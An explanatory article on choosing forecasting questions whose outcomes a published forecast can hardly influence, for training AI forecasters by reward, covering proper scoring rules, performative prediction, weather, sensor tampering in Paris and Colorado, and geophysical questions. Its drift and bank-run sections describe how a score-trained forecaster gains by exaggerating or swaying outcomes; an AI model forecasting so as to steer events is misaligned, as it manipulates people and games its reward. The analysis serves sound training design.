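# Forecasting questions whose outcomes a forecast can hardly influence, and their use in training AI forecasters

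## What does it mean for a question to be insulated from its forecast?

A forecasting question asks about a future or still unknown fact, and specifies a date and a rule for deciding the answer. An example is "Will the highest temperature at this weather station on 1 March exceed 15 °C?" The instrument, dataset or publication used to decide the answer is called the resolution source, which in this example is the station's temperature log. Forecasters answer with a probability, which anyone can score once the log is available.

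AI developers now train language models on forecasting questions by rewarding a model when its probabilities match real outcomes. This method assumes that the forecast doesn't affect what happens. If a published forecast can change the outcome, the reward can also favour forecasts that influence events. One possible remedy is to train only on questions whose outcomes a forecast can hardly influence, such as those about weather, earthquakes, eclipses, scheduled scientific measurements, or statistics that an agency compiles by a fixed method. Judging this remedy requires a definition of "hardly influence" precise enough to apply to particular questions.

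### Scoring a forecast and training on the score

The usual measure of a probability forecast is the Brier score. A forecast r scores (r − y)², where y is 1 if the answer turns out to be yes and 0 if it turns out to be no. Scores are averaged over questions, and lower is better. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the answer is yes and 0.49 if it is no, while a forecaster who always says 0.5 scores 0.25. If the true probability is p, the expected score of a forecast r is p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r², which is smallest at r = p. Forecasters therefore minimize the score they expect by reporting the probability they actually believe. Scoring rules with this property are called proper. Another proper rule is the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened.

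Calibration is a weaker requirement. A forecaster is calibrated if about 70% of the events they give a probability of 70% happen, and likewise for every other probability. Someone who always reports the base rate, the share of similar past questions with the answer yes, can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing between cases. The Brier score penalises both miscalibration and the failure to distinguish between cases.

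Outcome-based reinforcement learning uses such a score as a training signal. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin et al., 2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on questions from a prediction market, where people trade contracts on future events, and reported accuracy that matched or surpassed that of much larger models of the time. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski et al., 2026) describes a single training step in detail. The model receives a question and news dated before a cutoff, then generates four separate chains of reasoning, each ending in a probability. A second language model, which is not trained, reads later news and determines what happened. Each probability receives a reward based on its score. The training algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, then makes the chains with above-average rewards more likely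 and the others less likely.

Suppose the reward is the negative Brier score, the four probabilities are 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and the event happens. The rewards are −0.25, −0.16, −0.09 and −0.04, with a mean of −0.135, so the update favours 0.7 and 0.8, and 0.8 most of all. It would do so even if the true probability had been 0.6. If the event had not happened, the update would have favoured 0.5 most. These pulls balance at the right probability only over many questions, which is one reason the number of available questions matters so much. *Future-as-Label* used 5,120 questions, and training lowered the model's Brier score on 293 questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus from 0.247 to 0.179.

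All of those 5,120 questions already had answers when training began, so the model's forecasts could not affect them. The model could not have memorised the answers either, because the events came after its knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training text contains no information. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, likewise used more than 2,100 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket to train a model that searches for its own evidence, with a Brier-score reward. In *FutureWorld* (2026), by contrast, the model forecasts a rolling stream of open questions and receives its reward after they resolve. In such a live setting, and whenever people read a finished model's forecasts, the forecast comes before the outcome and can influence it.

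### Forecasts as causes

Forecast influence, or performativity, is the causal effect of a forecast on the outcome it predicts. A forecast can be self-fulfilling, as when a newspaper predicts a run on a bank and depositors respond by withdrawing their money. It can also be self-defeating, as when a traffic service predicts that a road will be empty and enough drivers switch to it to fill it.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with enough authority and reach would cause economic activity that changed the outcome it predicted. Morgenstern thought this difficulty was fundamental to predicting social events, as opposed to natural ones. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, gave a partial answer in 1954. If the outcome responds continuously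 to the forecast, at least one forecast will come true after it is published. (On a plot of the outcome against the forecast, both between 0 and 1, an unbroken curve from the left edge to the right must meet the diagonal, where the two are equal.) Such a self-consistent forecast is called a fixed point.

A forecast at a fixed point is accurate but can still cause harm. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives a bank-run example with three fixed points, at 10%, 60% and 90%. A newspaper could publish any of the three and be right. The expected Brier score at a fixed point p is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 at 10% and 90%, and 0.24 at 60%. A forecaster who cares only about minimizing this score would therefore prefer 10% or 90% to 60%, but would have no reason to prefer 10%, where the bank probably survives, to 90%.

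A good track record therefore cannot show that a question's outcome is free of the forecast's influence. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that a learning algorithm can efficiently find calibrated forecasts regardless of how the forecasts affect the outcomes, and points out that someone looking at the resulting data might well conclude that the forecaster had no influence. Evidence of insulation has to come from other sources, chiefly knowledge of how the outcome comes about.

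Whether a question is insulated depends on whether a causal path leads from the forecast to the answer, and the question's subject is only a rough guide to that. Morgenstern's division is a reasonable first guess, and *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review of the field by Fybish and Susnjak (2025), also describes feedback loops as less prevalent in weather prediction than in product recommendation or medical diagnosis. But Perdomo counts climate forecasts as performative, since they shape policies that affect later weather. Some social questions are also insulated. For example, a forecast of last month's unemployment can't change who had a job that month.

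### A definition

Let F be the published forecast and Y the recorded answer. A question is insulated if

P(Y | do(F = f)) = P(Y) for every possible forecast f.

The notation do(F = f), from the mathematics of causation, stands for an intervention in which someone sets the forecast to f and leaves everything else as it was. This differs from conditioning on the forecast. Rain is far more common on days with a published rain forecast of 90% than on other days, because the forecaster has seen the clouds, so P(rain | F = 0.9) is high. If someone replaced the forecast with 90% on a randomly chosen day, rain would be no more likely than usual, so P(rain | do(F = 0.9)) = P(rain). The definition of an insulated question excludes only a causal effect of the forecast on the answer, so the two can and should still be strongly correlated.

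The definition adapts one by Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. They call an outcome Y "forecast-invariant" given another variable A if P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A), where F is the forecast. In their example, A is whether a government imposes social distancing and Y is the number of Covid-19 infections that follow. A forecast of many infections may lead the government to impose distancing and so prevent them, but once the government has decided whether to impose it, the forecast has no further effect on the number of infections.

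Insulation as defined here drops the A, which makes the condition stricter, and training needs the stricter condition. Suppose that infections are almost certain to be few with distancing, but equally likely to be few or many without it. The forecaster may be unable to change either of those conditional probabilities. But if the forecast can sway the government, the forecaster still earns a better score by persuading it to choose distancing, because the result is then easier to predict. Boeken and colleagues prove in general that the classical proper scoring rules can fail to elicit correct forecasts even under forecast-invariance. The classical theory avoided this difficulty by assumption. Boeken and colleagues note that John McCarthy, in his 1956 paper on scoring rules, explicitly assumed that neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast could influence the event.

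The equation is slightly stricter than training requires. If publishing a forecast shifted the probability of Y by the same amount whatever the number, P(Y) with a forecast would differ from P(Y) without one. But the forecaster would have no incentive to choose a number for its effect on the outcome, because every number would have the same effect.

### The event and the record

Y is the recorded answer, which may differ from what happened. A forecast can influence it in two ways. Influence on the event changes what happens in the world, as when a forecast leads depositors to withdraw their money. Influence on the record changes only the measurement or publication that decides the question. The suspicions about a temperature sensor in Paris concern influence on the record, because they are about the sensor's reading and not the city's actual temperature.

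For a yes-or-no question the two routes combine as follows. When the forecast is f, let e(f) be the probability that the event happens, m(f) the probability that the record misses an event that did happen, and k(f) the probability that it shows an event that did not. Then

P(Y = 1 | do(F = f)) = e(f)(1 − m(f)) + (1 − e(f))k(f).

The question is insulated if all three quantities stay nearly constant as f varies. Suppose e is 0.3 whatever the forecast, and the record never misses an event. If a prominent high forecast raises the chance of a false reading from 0 to 0.1, perhaps because it draws bettors who are willing to tamper with the reading, the probability of a recorded yes rises from 0.30 to 0.37 even though the event is no more likely.

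The record that settles a question does not have to be accurate for the question to be insulated from its forecast. A thermometer that reads half a degree too warm gives some wrong answers, but those answers don't depend on what anyone has forecast. A more precise figure can be less insulated if an official with a view on the forecast has discretion over its last digit. Turtel and colleagues rely on the same distinction in *Future-as-Label*. The language model that determines their outcomes sometimes errs, but it never sees the forecasts, so Turtel and colleagues treat its errors as noise rather than something the forecaster could learn to exploit. Hiding the forecasts from this model protects the record from forecasts made inside the training program, but it would protect the record less well if the forecasts were public and the news articles the model reads had begun to repeat them.

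### How weak is weak enough?

Exact equality is too much to ask of most questions, so insulation has to be a matter of degree. A simple model makes the degree explicit. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, calls it drift. Let p be the probability of a yes without a forecast and r the report. After publication, the probability becomes

q = αr + (1 − α)p,

where α, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the influence. With α = 0.2, raising the report by ten percentage points raises the probability of the outcome by two.

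Which report gets the best expected Brier score? The expected score is q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r², which simplifies to q − 2qr + r². Substituting for q gives

(1 − 2α)r² + (α − 2(1 − α)p)r + (1 − α)p.

For α below 1/2 this is a parabola that opens upwards. Setting its derivative to zero gives the minimum:

r = p + α(2p − 1)/(2 − 4α),

provided that the result lies between 0 and 1. (Chan's own formula has an extra term for the cost of failing an audit; without audits it reduces to this one.) The best report equals p only if α = 0 or p = 1/2. Otherwise it lies further from one half than p does: the forecaster exaggerates, and the exaggeration pulls the outcome some way after it.

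For p = 0.7, where an honest report has an expected score of 0.21, the numbers are these:

| Influence α | Best report r | Resulting probability q | Improvement in expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.702 | 0.700 | 0.000004 |
| 0.05 | 0.711 | 0.701 | 0.0001 |
| 0.2 | 0.767 | 0.713 | 0.0027 |
| 0.375 | 1.000 | 0.813 | 0.0225 |

The distortion of the report shrinks roughly in proportion to α. The reward for it, α²(2p − 1)²/(4 − 8α), shrinks roughly in proportion to α², as does the shift in the outcome. Cutting the influence from 0.2 to 0.01, a factor of twenty, cuts the reward for exaggerating by a factor of about 650. This is the main quantitative argument for accepting questions that are nearly insulated. A small incentive remains, however, and if it points in the same direction on a great many questions, its effects could in principle add up during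 training.

The best report reaches certainty at a smaller α when p is closer to 1. For p = 0.7 this happens at α = 0.375, and for p = 0.95 at about α = 0.09. Near-certain questions therefore need better insulation than doubtful ones if the reports are to resemble honest probabilities.

The same algebra covers self-defeating influence, where α is negative, as long as q remains a probability. With α = −0.2 and p = 0.7, the best report is about 0.671, an understatement that raises the outcome probability to about 0.706. The outcome probability again moves away from one half, although the report moves in the opposite direction from before. In this model, the Brier score rewards making the event more predictable whether α is positive or negative.

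Oesterheld and colleagues derive a bound that does not depend on the straight-line form of the model. If a change in the report never changes the outcome probability by more than α times as much, then under the Brier score the best report differs from the probability it brings about by at most α/2. An influence of 0.01 thus limits the misstatement to half a percentage point. An α below 1 also guarantees a single fixed point, so only one forecast is self-consistent, unlike in the bank run. Oesterheld and colleagues also show that the problem extends beyond the Brier score. Under fairly mild assumptions about how outcomes respond, the best report under any smooth strictly proper rule is almost never an interior fixed point.

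These results leave open the value of α for any real question. Chan treats it as a free parameter, as do Oesterheld and colleagues. It also depends on both the question and the forecaster. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which have no causal power, from public ones, and even a forecast of a bank run has an α of zero if nobody reads it. A question is insulated if α would stay close to zero even if the forecaster had a large and attentive audience.

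### A related test in US law

Derivatives law contains a similar idea. The U.S. Code, in title 7, section 1a(19)(iv), includes among "excluded commodities" an occurrence or contingency that is "beyond the control of the parties to the relevant contract, agreement, or transaction" and that has a financial, commercial or economic consequence. In June 2026 the federal regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), proposed new rules for event contracts, the contracts that prediction markets sell, in *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations*. *Game Plan or Game Changer*, from the law firm Katten, explains that in a review under the rule on prohibited contracts, the CFTC first asks whether a contract in an excluded commodity is based on such an occurrence or contingency.

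An event can be beyond the control of the parties to a contract and still be influenced by people who read a forecast of it. Two traders with a contract on a bank run do not control the depositors, but a widely read forecast could start the run. Conversely, if a laboratory bets on the reading of its own instrument, it can control the result, yet a stranger's published forecast of that reading may have no effect. The statutory wording covers the occurrence and its extent, with no separate condition for the record that settles the contract.

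## Are weather questions insulated?

A reader who sees a forecast of 86°F for Dallas tomorrow may carry more water or cancel a run, but nothing the reader does will noticeably warm the air at the airport thermometer, because that would take too much energy. Warming a layer of air one kilometre deep over a city of 1,000 square kilometres by 1 °C takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ joules, which is what some 330 large power stations produce in an hour, and the wind then carries the warm air away.

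A forecast would most likely influence the weather through air conditioning, which pumps heat into the street. Salamanca and colleagues simulated this for Phoenix in 2014 and found that the waste heat raised night-time temperatures by more than 1 °C in some places. The effect near the ground was negligible during the day, when the daily high usually occurs. People also turn on air conditioning mostly because they are hot, whatever the forecast was. This influence is real, but for tomorrow's high it must be far below 1%, the level at which the reward for exaggerating had almost vanished in the previous section's model. Forecasts of the climate decades ahead can have more influence because they can change policy.

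### The objection from chaos

The atmosphere is chaotic, so tiny differences in its state grow until they change the weather everywhere. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz asked in 1972 whether the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. If it could, so could the movements of a person who reads a forecast and takes an umbrella. In this sense, every published forecast changes the weather a few weeks later, so no weather question would be free of its forecast's influence.

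Lorenz gave most of the answer when he noted that if a flap of a butterfly's wings can cause a tornado, it can equally well prevent one. The definition of an insulated question concerns probabilities, and an influence whose direction nobody can predict does not change them. For example, someone who coughs during a lottery draw may change which ball comes out, but every ticket still has the same odds.

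A forecast's effect on the probability of rain can be bounded. Suppose that all anyone knows about today's atmosphere is a probability distribution over its possible states. Some of those states lead to rain in Dallas in two weeks, and the probability of rain then is the probability that today's state is one of them. Publishing one forecast instead of another shifts today's state very slightly. If the uncertainty in the direction of the shift is normal with standard deviation σ, a shift of size δ changes the probability of any set of states by at most about 0.4 × δ/σ. A shift one thousandth the size of the uncertainty therefore changes the probability of rain by at most 0.0004. The bound holds for rain tomorrow and for rain next month, however intricately chaos has mixed the states that lead to rain with those that don't.

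The bound depends on σ, and therefore on how much people know. A being that knew the position of every air molecule, and could compute the consequences faster than they unfolded, could steer the weather by choosing when to cough. No forecaster is close to being able to do this. Insulation only requires that no one can steer the outcome, so the kind of effect a butterfly has on the weather is harmless.

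### Weather and its consequences

All of this applies to physical variables such as temperature, rainfall and wind speed at a station, but not to how the weather affects people. In January 2015 the National Weather Service forecast around two feet of snow or more for New York City, and the state's governor shut the subway in advance because of the forecast. Central Park received just under ten inches. A question about the depth of snow in the park would have been insulated from the forecast, but a question about whether the subway would close would not.

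Weather forecasts can influence deaths, damage, cancelled flights and school closures, because warnings are meant to change them. Power demand can also respond to warnings. During a heat wave in September 2022, when the grid was close to a shortage, California officials sent a text message asking residents to save electricity, and demand fell by more than a gigawatt within minutes.

Forecasts can affect some quantities that look purely physical. The level of a river below a dam depends on how much water the operator releases, and operators release water when they expect heavy rain. Smog depends partly on traffic, and a forecast of bad air can come with a request to drive less. Counts of hail and tornado reports depend on people being there to look. A forecast of severe storms puts volunteer spotters on alert, which may raise the number of reports without changing the storms themselves.

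### Deliberate modification

People also try to change the weather on purpose. In cloud seeding, an aircraft or a generator on the ground releases particles, usually silver iodide, into clouds whose droplets are below freezing but still liquid. Ice crystals form on the particles, grow and fall as snow. Utilities and state agencies in the western United States seed winter storms to increase their water supply, and China and the United Arab Emirates run national programmes. In a December 2024 review, the US Government Accountability Office counted nine states with active programmes. In the studies it examined, estimates of the extra precipitation ranged from 0 to 20%.

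Three cloud-seeding flights over Idaho in January 2017 gave unusually clear measurements because little natural snow was falling, which let Friedrich and colleagues separate it from the seeded snow (*Quantifying Snowfall from Orographic Cloud Seeding*, 2020). Gauges beneath the seeded cloud collected between 0.05 and 0.3 mm of additional water, and the most productive flight yielded about 340,000 cubic metres over the whole area. A six-winter randomised experiment in Wyoming found an increase of only 3%, which could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.28).

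Seeding crews use forecasts to decide when to fly, so a forecast can affect precipitation. But they rely on their own assessment of cloud temperature and liquid water, and a stranger's published probability that a gauge will pass some threshold gives them no reason to take off. The effect of seeding is also small compared with the thresholds in typical questions. American stations count a day as wet if they record at least 0.01 inches (0.25 mm) of precipitation, so the best Idaho result would be barely enough to turn a dry day into a wet one at a gauge under the seeded cloud. It would hardly matter to a question about ten inches of snow, and not at all to one about the high temperature in Dallas.

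Public celebrations are an exception. Forecasts of rain have prompted authorities in Moscow and Beijing to seed clouds in an attempt to keep parades and ceremonies dry, though it is doubtful how well this works. Anyone compiling a training set can leave out questions about rain in Moscow on 9 May and about winter precipitation in areas that seeding programmes target.

### The Paris temperature readings

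A forecast can hardly influence the weather, but people can tamper with the measurements used to settle a question about it. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The real-world consequences of gambling on the weather*, by the historian Jamie Pietruska, quotes a newspaper's claim that monsoon betting in nineteenth-century India offered "no opportunity for cheating", since nobody could make it rain. Reports of tampering with the rain gauges surfaced anyway. In American cities in the 1920s, gamblers offered weather officials bribes of up to $1,000 to falsify the temperatures that newspapers printed.

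A modern case is the suspected tampering with a weather station at Paris Charles de Gaulle airport in April 2026. The prediction market Polymarket sold daily contracts on the highest temperature in Paris and settled them by the readings of this one automatic station, run by the national weather service, Météo-France. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that the station recorded sudden jumps of 4 °C and 5 °C on the evenings of 6 and 15 April, and that each jump set the maximum for the day. On 6 April the reading reached about 22 °C at around 7 p.m., after an afternoon that had averaged 18 °C, according to CNN's *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, by Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim. On 15 April the temperature peaked at 18.8 °C in the late afternoon and fell to 16.9 °C,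 then rose to 21.9 °C within twelve minutes while the humidity dropped abruptly. By 10 p.m. it was back at about 16 °C, according to Antena 3's *Anchetă în Franța*, a Romanian summary of reporting by the New York Times.

People bet about $1.4 million on the contracts for the two days, and each day's total was more than double the usual volume for Paris that month. One account staked $119 on 15 April and made a profit of $21,398, according to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). The stake was twenty times the account's typical bet, and the odds implied a probability of about 0.6% for the winning outcome. Kennedy and colleagues put one user's winnings on 6 April at $14,000, while Clubic's *L'arnaque la plus improbable de 2026* (2026) puts the winnings that day at $16,500.

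Members of a French weather association noticed the readings and told Météo-France, as did Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist whose firm monitors the station to certify insurance policies. NPR also cites an analysis by the firm Bubblemaps, which found no similar spike at any other station in the area. Météo-France's technicians examined the data and inspected the station. The service then filed a complaint with the airport police alleging tampering with the operation of an automated data processing system. From 19 April, Polymarket used the station at Le Bourget airport to settle its Paris contracts instead, but it did not cancel the earlier contracts or refund the bets, according to Quirino Mealha of Euronews.

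The cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation on 4 May, according to *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026) by the ANJ, France's gambling regulator. On 16 July, the ANJ ordered internet providers to block Polymarket on the ground that the site promoted illegal gambling. The regulator wrote only that the sensors "may have been hacked". Météo-France said at the end of August that the investigation was still going on, according to Claims Journal's *Kalshi Weather Odds Are Coming to a Weather App Near You* (2026).

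The jumps and the payouts are documented. The claim that somebody interfered with the sensor is an allegation, though the readings from neighbouring stations support it well. The claim that the winning bettors were involved is also an allegation, and the evidence for it is weaker because a lucky or observant gambler could have placed the same bets.

If the allegation is true, the motive was money, but in a betting market the forecast sets the reward. When the market gives an outcome a probability f, a contract that pays $1 costs about f dollars, so a winning bet returns about 1/f times the stake. That is twice the stake at 50%, but about 180 times at the odds of 15 April. The less likely the market considers an outcome, the more someone can earn from a false reading. In the notation of the previous section, k(f), the chance that the record shows an event that did not happen, may therefore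 rise as f falls. This influence would be self-defeating and would act entirely through the thermometer.

### The Colorado rain gauges

Two farmers, Patrick Esch and Ed Dean Jagers, tampered with rain gauges in southeastern Colorado between July 2016 and June 2017 so that the gauges recorded less rain than fell. Both pleaded guilty, which settled the main facts. Federal crop insurance pays out when precipitation is below normal. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Colorado, in *Two Southeastern Colorado Farmers Sentenced to Federal Prison*, some of the gauges belonged to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and were maintained by the National Weather Service. A court sentenced Esch to two months in prison and Jagers to six, and ordered them to pay a combined $3.1 million in restitution. They agreed to pay another $3.5 million to settle civil claims,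 which remain allegations except for what the two men admitted in their guilty pleas.

Neither case required influencing the weather. When a question is decided by one instrument that people can reach, the question is only as insulated as the instrument is secure. The Colorado case also shows that prediction markets are not the only reason to tamper, because the money came from an insurance scheme.

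### Protecting the record

The simplest protection is to use several stations and take the median. Suppose three stations around a city report highs of 18.4, 18.6 and 21.9 °C, the last of them false. The mean is 19.6 °C, a degree too high, while the median is 18.6 °C. To move the median far, someone would have to falsify two stations out of the three. (Neighbouring stations share the same weather, so three readings make one robust question and not three independent ones.)

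Gridded analyses extend the idea by estimating the weather in every cell of a map from nearby observations. One federal insurance programme uses a rainfall index based on NOAA's interpolated daily precipitation, with cells measuring 0.25 degrees of latitude by 0.25 degrees of longitude, according to the USDA Risk Management Agency (2024), the part of the Department of Agriculture that runs crop insurance. The Justice Department did not say which programmes the Colorado farmers defrauded, so their case is not evidence about this index. Averaging reduces the effect of a false reading but does not remove it. If a cell's value is the simple average of the four nearest gauges and 40 mm falls on all of them, one gauge stuck at zero lowers the value to 30 mm and two lower it to 20 mm. A false reading has more effect when there are fewer good gauges around it, and farming country may have few.

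Quality control can catch a false reading, whereas averaging only dilutes its effect. Under a deal announced in August 2026, The Weather Company checks observations against nearby stations and weather-model analyses before the prediction market Kalshi uses them to settle contracts. Claims Journal reports that the company's system also takes in readings from more than 400,000 personal weather stations. Such a check should flag a jump of 5 °C in twelve minutes at one station if none of its neighbours show it. But checking gives the company some discretion over the record, and the company also plans to show Kalshi's odds to some users of its website and app. A rule fixed in advance, such as rejecting any reading that differs from the neighbours' median by more than a stated amount, would leave less room for judgement.

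A training set has advantages over a market here. A market has to pay out soon after the day ends, whereas a developer can wait for the weather service to finish checking its archive and can drop any day that still looks odd. The developer can also choose stations on which nobody has bet. That choice will matter more if betting keeps growing. Kalshi says that trading in its weather and climate contracts rose 500% in a year and is on track to reach $1.1 billion annually. But the contracts cover a modest number of cities, mostly using one station each, and thousands of stations around the world have public records. When no money is at stake, nobody gains from a false reading, so the record is nearly as well insulated as the weather itself.

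### What skill a weather question asks for

Whether a question is insulated doesn't determine whether it is worth answering. A typical contract is on whether the high in Dallas will be 84–85°F. The station reports whole degrees, so the answer is yes if the temperature before rounding is between 83.5 and 85.5°F. If the weather forecast amounts to a normal distribution with a mean of 86°F and a standard deviation of 2.5°F, these limits are 1.0 and 0.2 standard deviations below the mean. The probabilities of a temperature below each limit are 0.159 and 0.421, so the probability of a yes is the difference, 0.26.

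The answer depends heavily on the spread, which grows with lead time, the time between the forecast and the day it covers. The table below keeps the mean at 86. The lead times are approximate for American stations and vary a good deal with season and terrain.

| Roughly typical of | Average miss | Standard deviation | Probability of 84–85°F |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day ahead | 2°F | 2.5°F | 0.26 |
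| Three or four days ahead | 3°F | 4°F | 0.18 |
| A week ahead | 5°F | 6°F | 0.13 |
| The time of year alone | 6°F | 8°F | 0.10 |

Both the mean and the spread come from numerical weather prediction. A weather centre combines millions of observations into an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, then uses the equations of fluid motion and heat to step that state forward on a global grid. It repeats the run from slightly different starting points to measure the uncertainty, which gives an ensemble of forecasts. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs about fifty at a time. If 13 out of 50 predict a Dallas high of 84 or 85°F, the raw estimate is 0.26, and no normal curve is needed. Physical models of this kind gained about one day of useful lead time per decade. Detailed daily forecasts lose their value after about two weeks, when chaos has spread the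 ensemble across the full range of weather possible for the season.

Since about 2023, machine-learned weather models have overtaken physical ones on many measures. They are trained on decades of past atmospheric states to predict the next state from the current one, and they produce a forecast in minutes. Google DeepMind's GenCast, which Price and colleagues described in *Nature* in December 2024, was more accurate than ECMWF's physical ensemble on 97.2% of 1,320 combinations of variable and lead time, and on 99.8% of those more than 36 hours ahead. In July 2025 ECMWF began running a machine-learned ensemble alongside its physical one, and reported improvements of up to 20%, including for surface temperature. In November 2025 Google released WeatherNext 2, which it says improved on its predecessor for 99.9% of variables and lead times up to 15 days. These are mostly the developers' own comparisons,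 and they average accuracy over a global grid, so they don't show how well a model predicts the single thermometer reading that settles a contract. The learned models also start from the same physical analysis of current conditions, so they still depend partly on the older method.

Individual forecasts are still sometimes badly wrong. In August 2026 the brokerage Interactive Brokers, which sells temperature contracts, listed a case in which Seattle's high was 75°F and what it called "the American model" had forecast 85°F. If forecast errors followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2.5°F, a miss that large would happen about once in 16,000 days. This was the largest error on the list and came from a single model rather than an ensemble, but it suggests that a good forecaster should give extreme outcomes more weight than the normal distribution does.

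A language model can add only a little to a numerical weather forecast. If the true probability in Dallas is 0.26, a forecaster who reports it has an expected Brier score of 0.193. One who knows only the time of year would say 0.10 and expect 0.220, so the weather model improves the expected score on this question by 0.027. Suppose the language model has learned that this thermometer runs a degree cooler than the weather model predicts. It would move the mean to 85 and the probability to 0.31. If the correction is right, its expected score improves by about 0.002, less than a tenth as much. Most of a language model's skill on weather markets comes from the numerical forecast, and without access to one it could do little better than the base rate.

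## Which geophysical and astronomical questions are insulated?

Many more questions can be asked about the solid Earth, the oceans, the Sun and the planets, and a forecast cannot change the answers to most of them. The exceptions are questions where someone controls part of the process, follows the forecasts and has a reason to act on them. The table shows who usually keeps the record for each subject, what people could do to change the answer, and how predictable the outcome is.

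| Subject | Usual resolution source | How people could change the answer | Predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural earthquakes | US Geological Survey (USGS) catalogue | No known way | Little beyond the base rate, except for aftershocks |
| Volcanic eruptions | Smithsonian Institution, local observatories | Barriers can redirect lava but not stop an eruption | Hours to weeks of warning at well-monitored volcanoes, often none elsewhere |
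| Tides | Tide gauges | Storm barriers | Centimetres, years ahead, apart from the effect of weather |
| River levels | Stream gauges | Dams and diversions | Days ahead, longer for snowmelt |
| Wildfires | Official or satellite totals of burned area | Starting, preventing and fighting fires | Dangerous weather several days ahead, single ignitions hardly at all |
| Air quality | Government monitors | Limits on traffic and factories | A few days ahead |
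| El Niño | Index of Pacific sea temperature | No practical way | Several months ahead, less well before the northern spring |
| Geomagnetic storms | Kp index of magnetic disturbance | No known way | One to three days ahead, though the strength often stays unclear until the last hour |
| Sunspot numbers | Royal Observatory of Belgium | No known way | The 11-year cycle roughly, single months poorly |
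| Eclipses | Published computations | No known way | Seconds, decades ahead |
| Comet brightness | Observers' reports | No practical way | Position precisely, brightness poorly |
| Asteroid orbits | NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory | Deflection by spacecraft | Usually precise after weeks or months of observation |

Careless wording can make a question on any of these subjects less insulated. A volcano observatory raises its alert level when it expects an eruption, and NOAA declares an El Niño only if its forecasters expect the warm water to persist. A question about the alert or the declaration is therefore partly about a forecast, which another influential forecast could sway. Asking about the eruption itself or the sea temperature avoids this problem. Questions about comet brightness have a milder version of it, because many reports come from amateurs who compare the comet with nearby stars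 by eye and already know how bright it is predicted to be.

### Hazards that people partly control

Most earthquakes release stress that has built up over centuries as tectonic plates move, but oil and gas operations cause some. A fault slips when the shear stress along it exceeds μ(σ − p), where μ is the coefficient of friction, σ is the stress pressing the fault's two sides together and p is the pressure of fluid in the rock. In Oklahoma, companies pumped large volumes of salty wastewater from oil and gas production into a deep rock layer, which raised p and let faults that were already close to slipping give way. USGS's *Lists, Maps, and Statistics* gives 41 earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more in the state in 2010 and 888 in 2015, when California had 130.

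Where injection wells cause earthquakes, a forecast of more earthquakes can lead to fewer, because regulators can respond by limiting injection. In 2016 the USGS published its first one-year hazard forecast that included induced earthquakes, and around the same time Oklahoma's regulator ordered companies to inject less. By 2017 the state's yearly earthquake count had fallen by more than half. Low oil prices had also reduced injection, so it is hard to tell how much of the decline the regulator caused, let alone how much the forecast did.

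At the Groningen gas field in the Netherlands, extraction lowered the pore pressure p, which on its own would have made the faults more stable. But the depleted rock compacted unevenly across the faults, which raised the shear stress. The Dutch government eventually set yearly production limits based partly on forecasts of the earthquakes each level of production would cause. Production ended in October 2023, though some earthquakes continue while the pressure evens out. A training set can exclude regions with large-scale injection or extraction. It can also include only questions about larger earthquakes, since the strongest in Oklahoma's surge had a magnitude of 5.8.

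Dam operators release water when they expect heavy rain, and at Lake Mendocino in California engineers also keep extra water in the reservoir when no large storm is forecast. Rivers without dams are much safer subjects for questions, and the USGS lists more than 700 stream gauges in basins with little human influence.

Tide forecasts can affect the water level in Venice, because since 2020 the city has been able to close its lagoon with movable barriers when it expects very high water, typically above 110 cm on the local gauge. If the city forecasts 130 cm, it closes the barriers and the water in the lagoon stays lower. If it forecasts 80 cm when a storm is about to bring 130 cm, the barriers stay open and the water reaches 130 cm, so both forecasts are wrong. Grunberg and Modigliani showed that some forecast will remain correct after people react to it if the outcome responds continuously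 to the forecast, but here the outcome jumps at a threshold, so their result doesn't apply. Questions about gauges on the open coast don't have this problem.

Burned area is a poor choice for an insulated question, except perhaps in remote northern forests where lightning starts most fires and crews let many of them burn. People start roughly 85% of wildfires in the United States, and they fight most of the others. A forecast of hot, dry wind can lead officials to ban campfires, fire agencies to put crews on standby and utilities to switch off power lines that might spark. Air quality is also a poor choice, because governments can act on smog forecasts. In December 2015, a forecast of several days of smog led Beijing to order about half its cars off the roads and to halt some factories and construction work.

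### Asteroid 2024 YR4

Gravity determines an asteroid's path, as it does the timing of eclipses, but people can now change an asteroid's orbit. The asteroid 2024 YR4, about 60 metres across, shows when they might do so. A survey telescope in Chile discovered it on 27 December 2024, and monitoring centres soon identified a possible collision with Earth on 22 December 2032 (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026, *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4*). By the end of January the probability of a collision had passed 1%, and the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) issued its first official notification of a potential impact.

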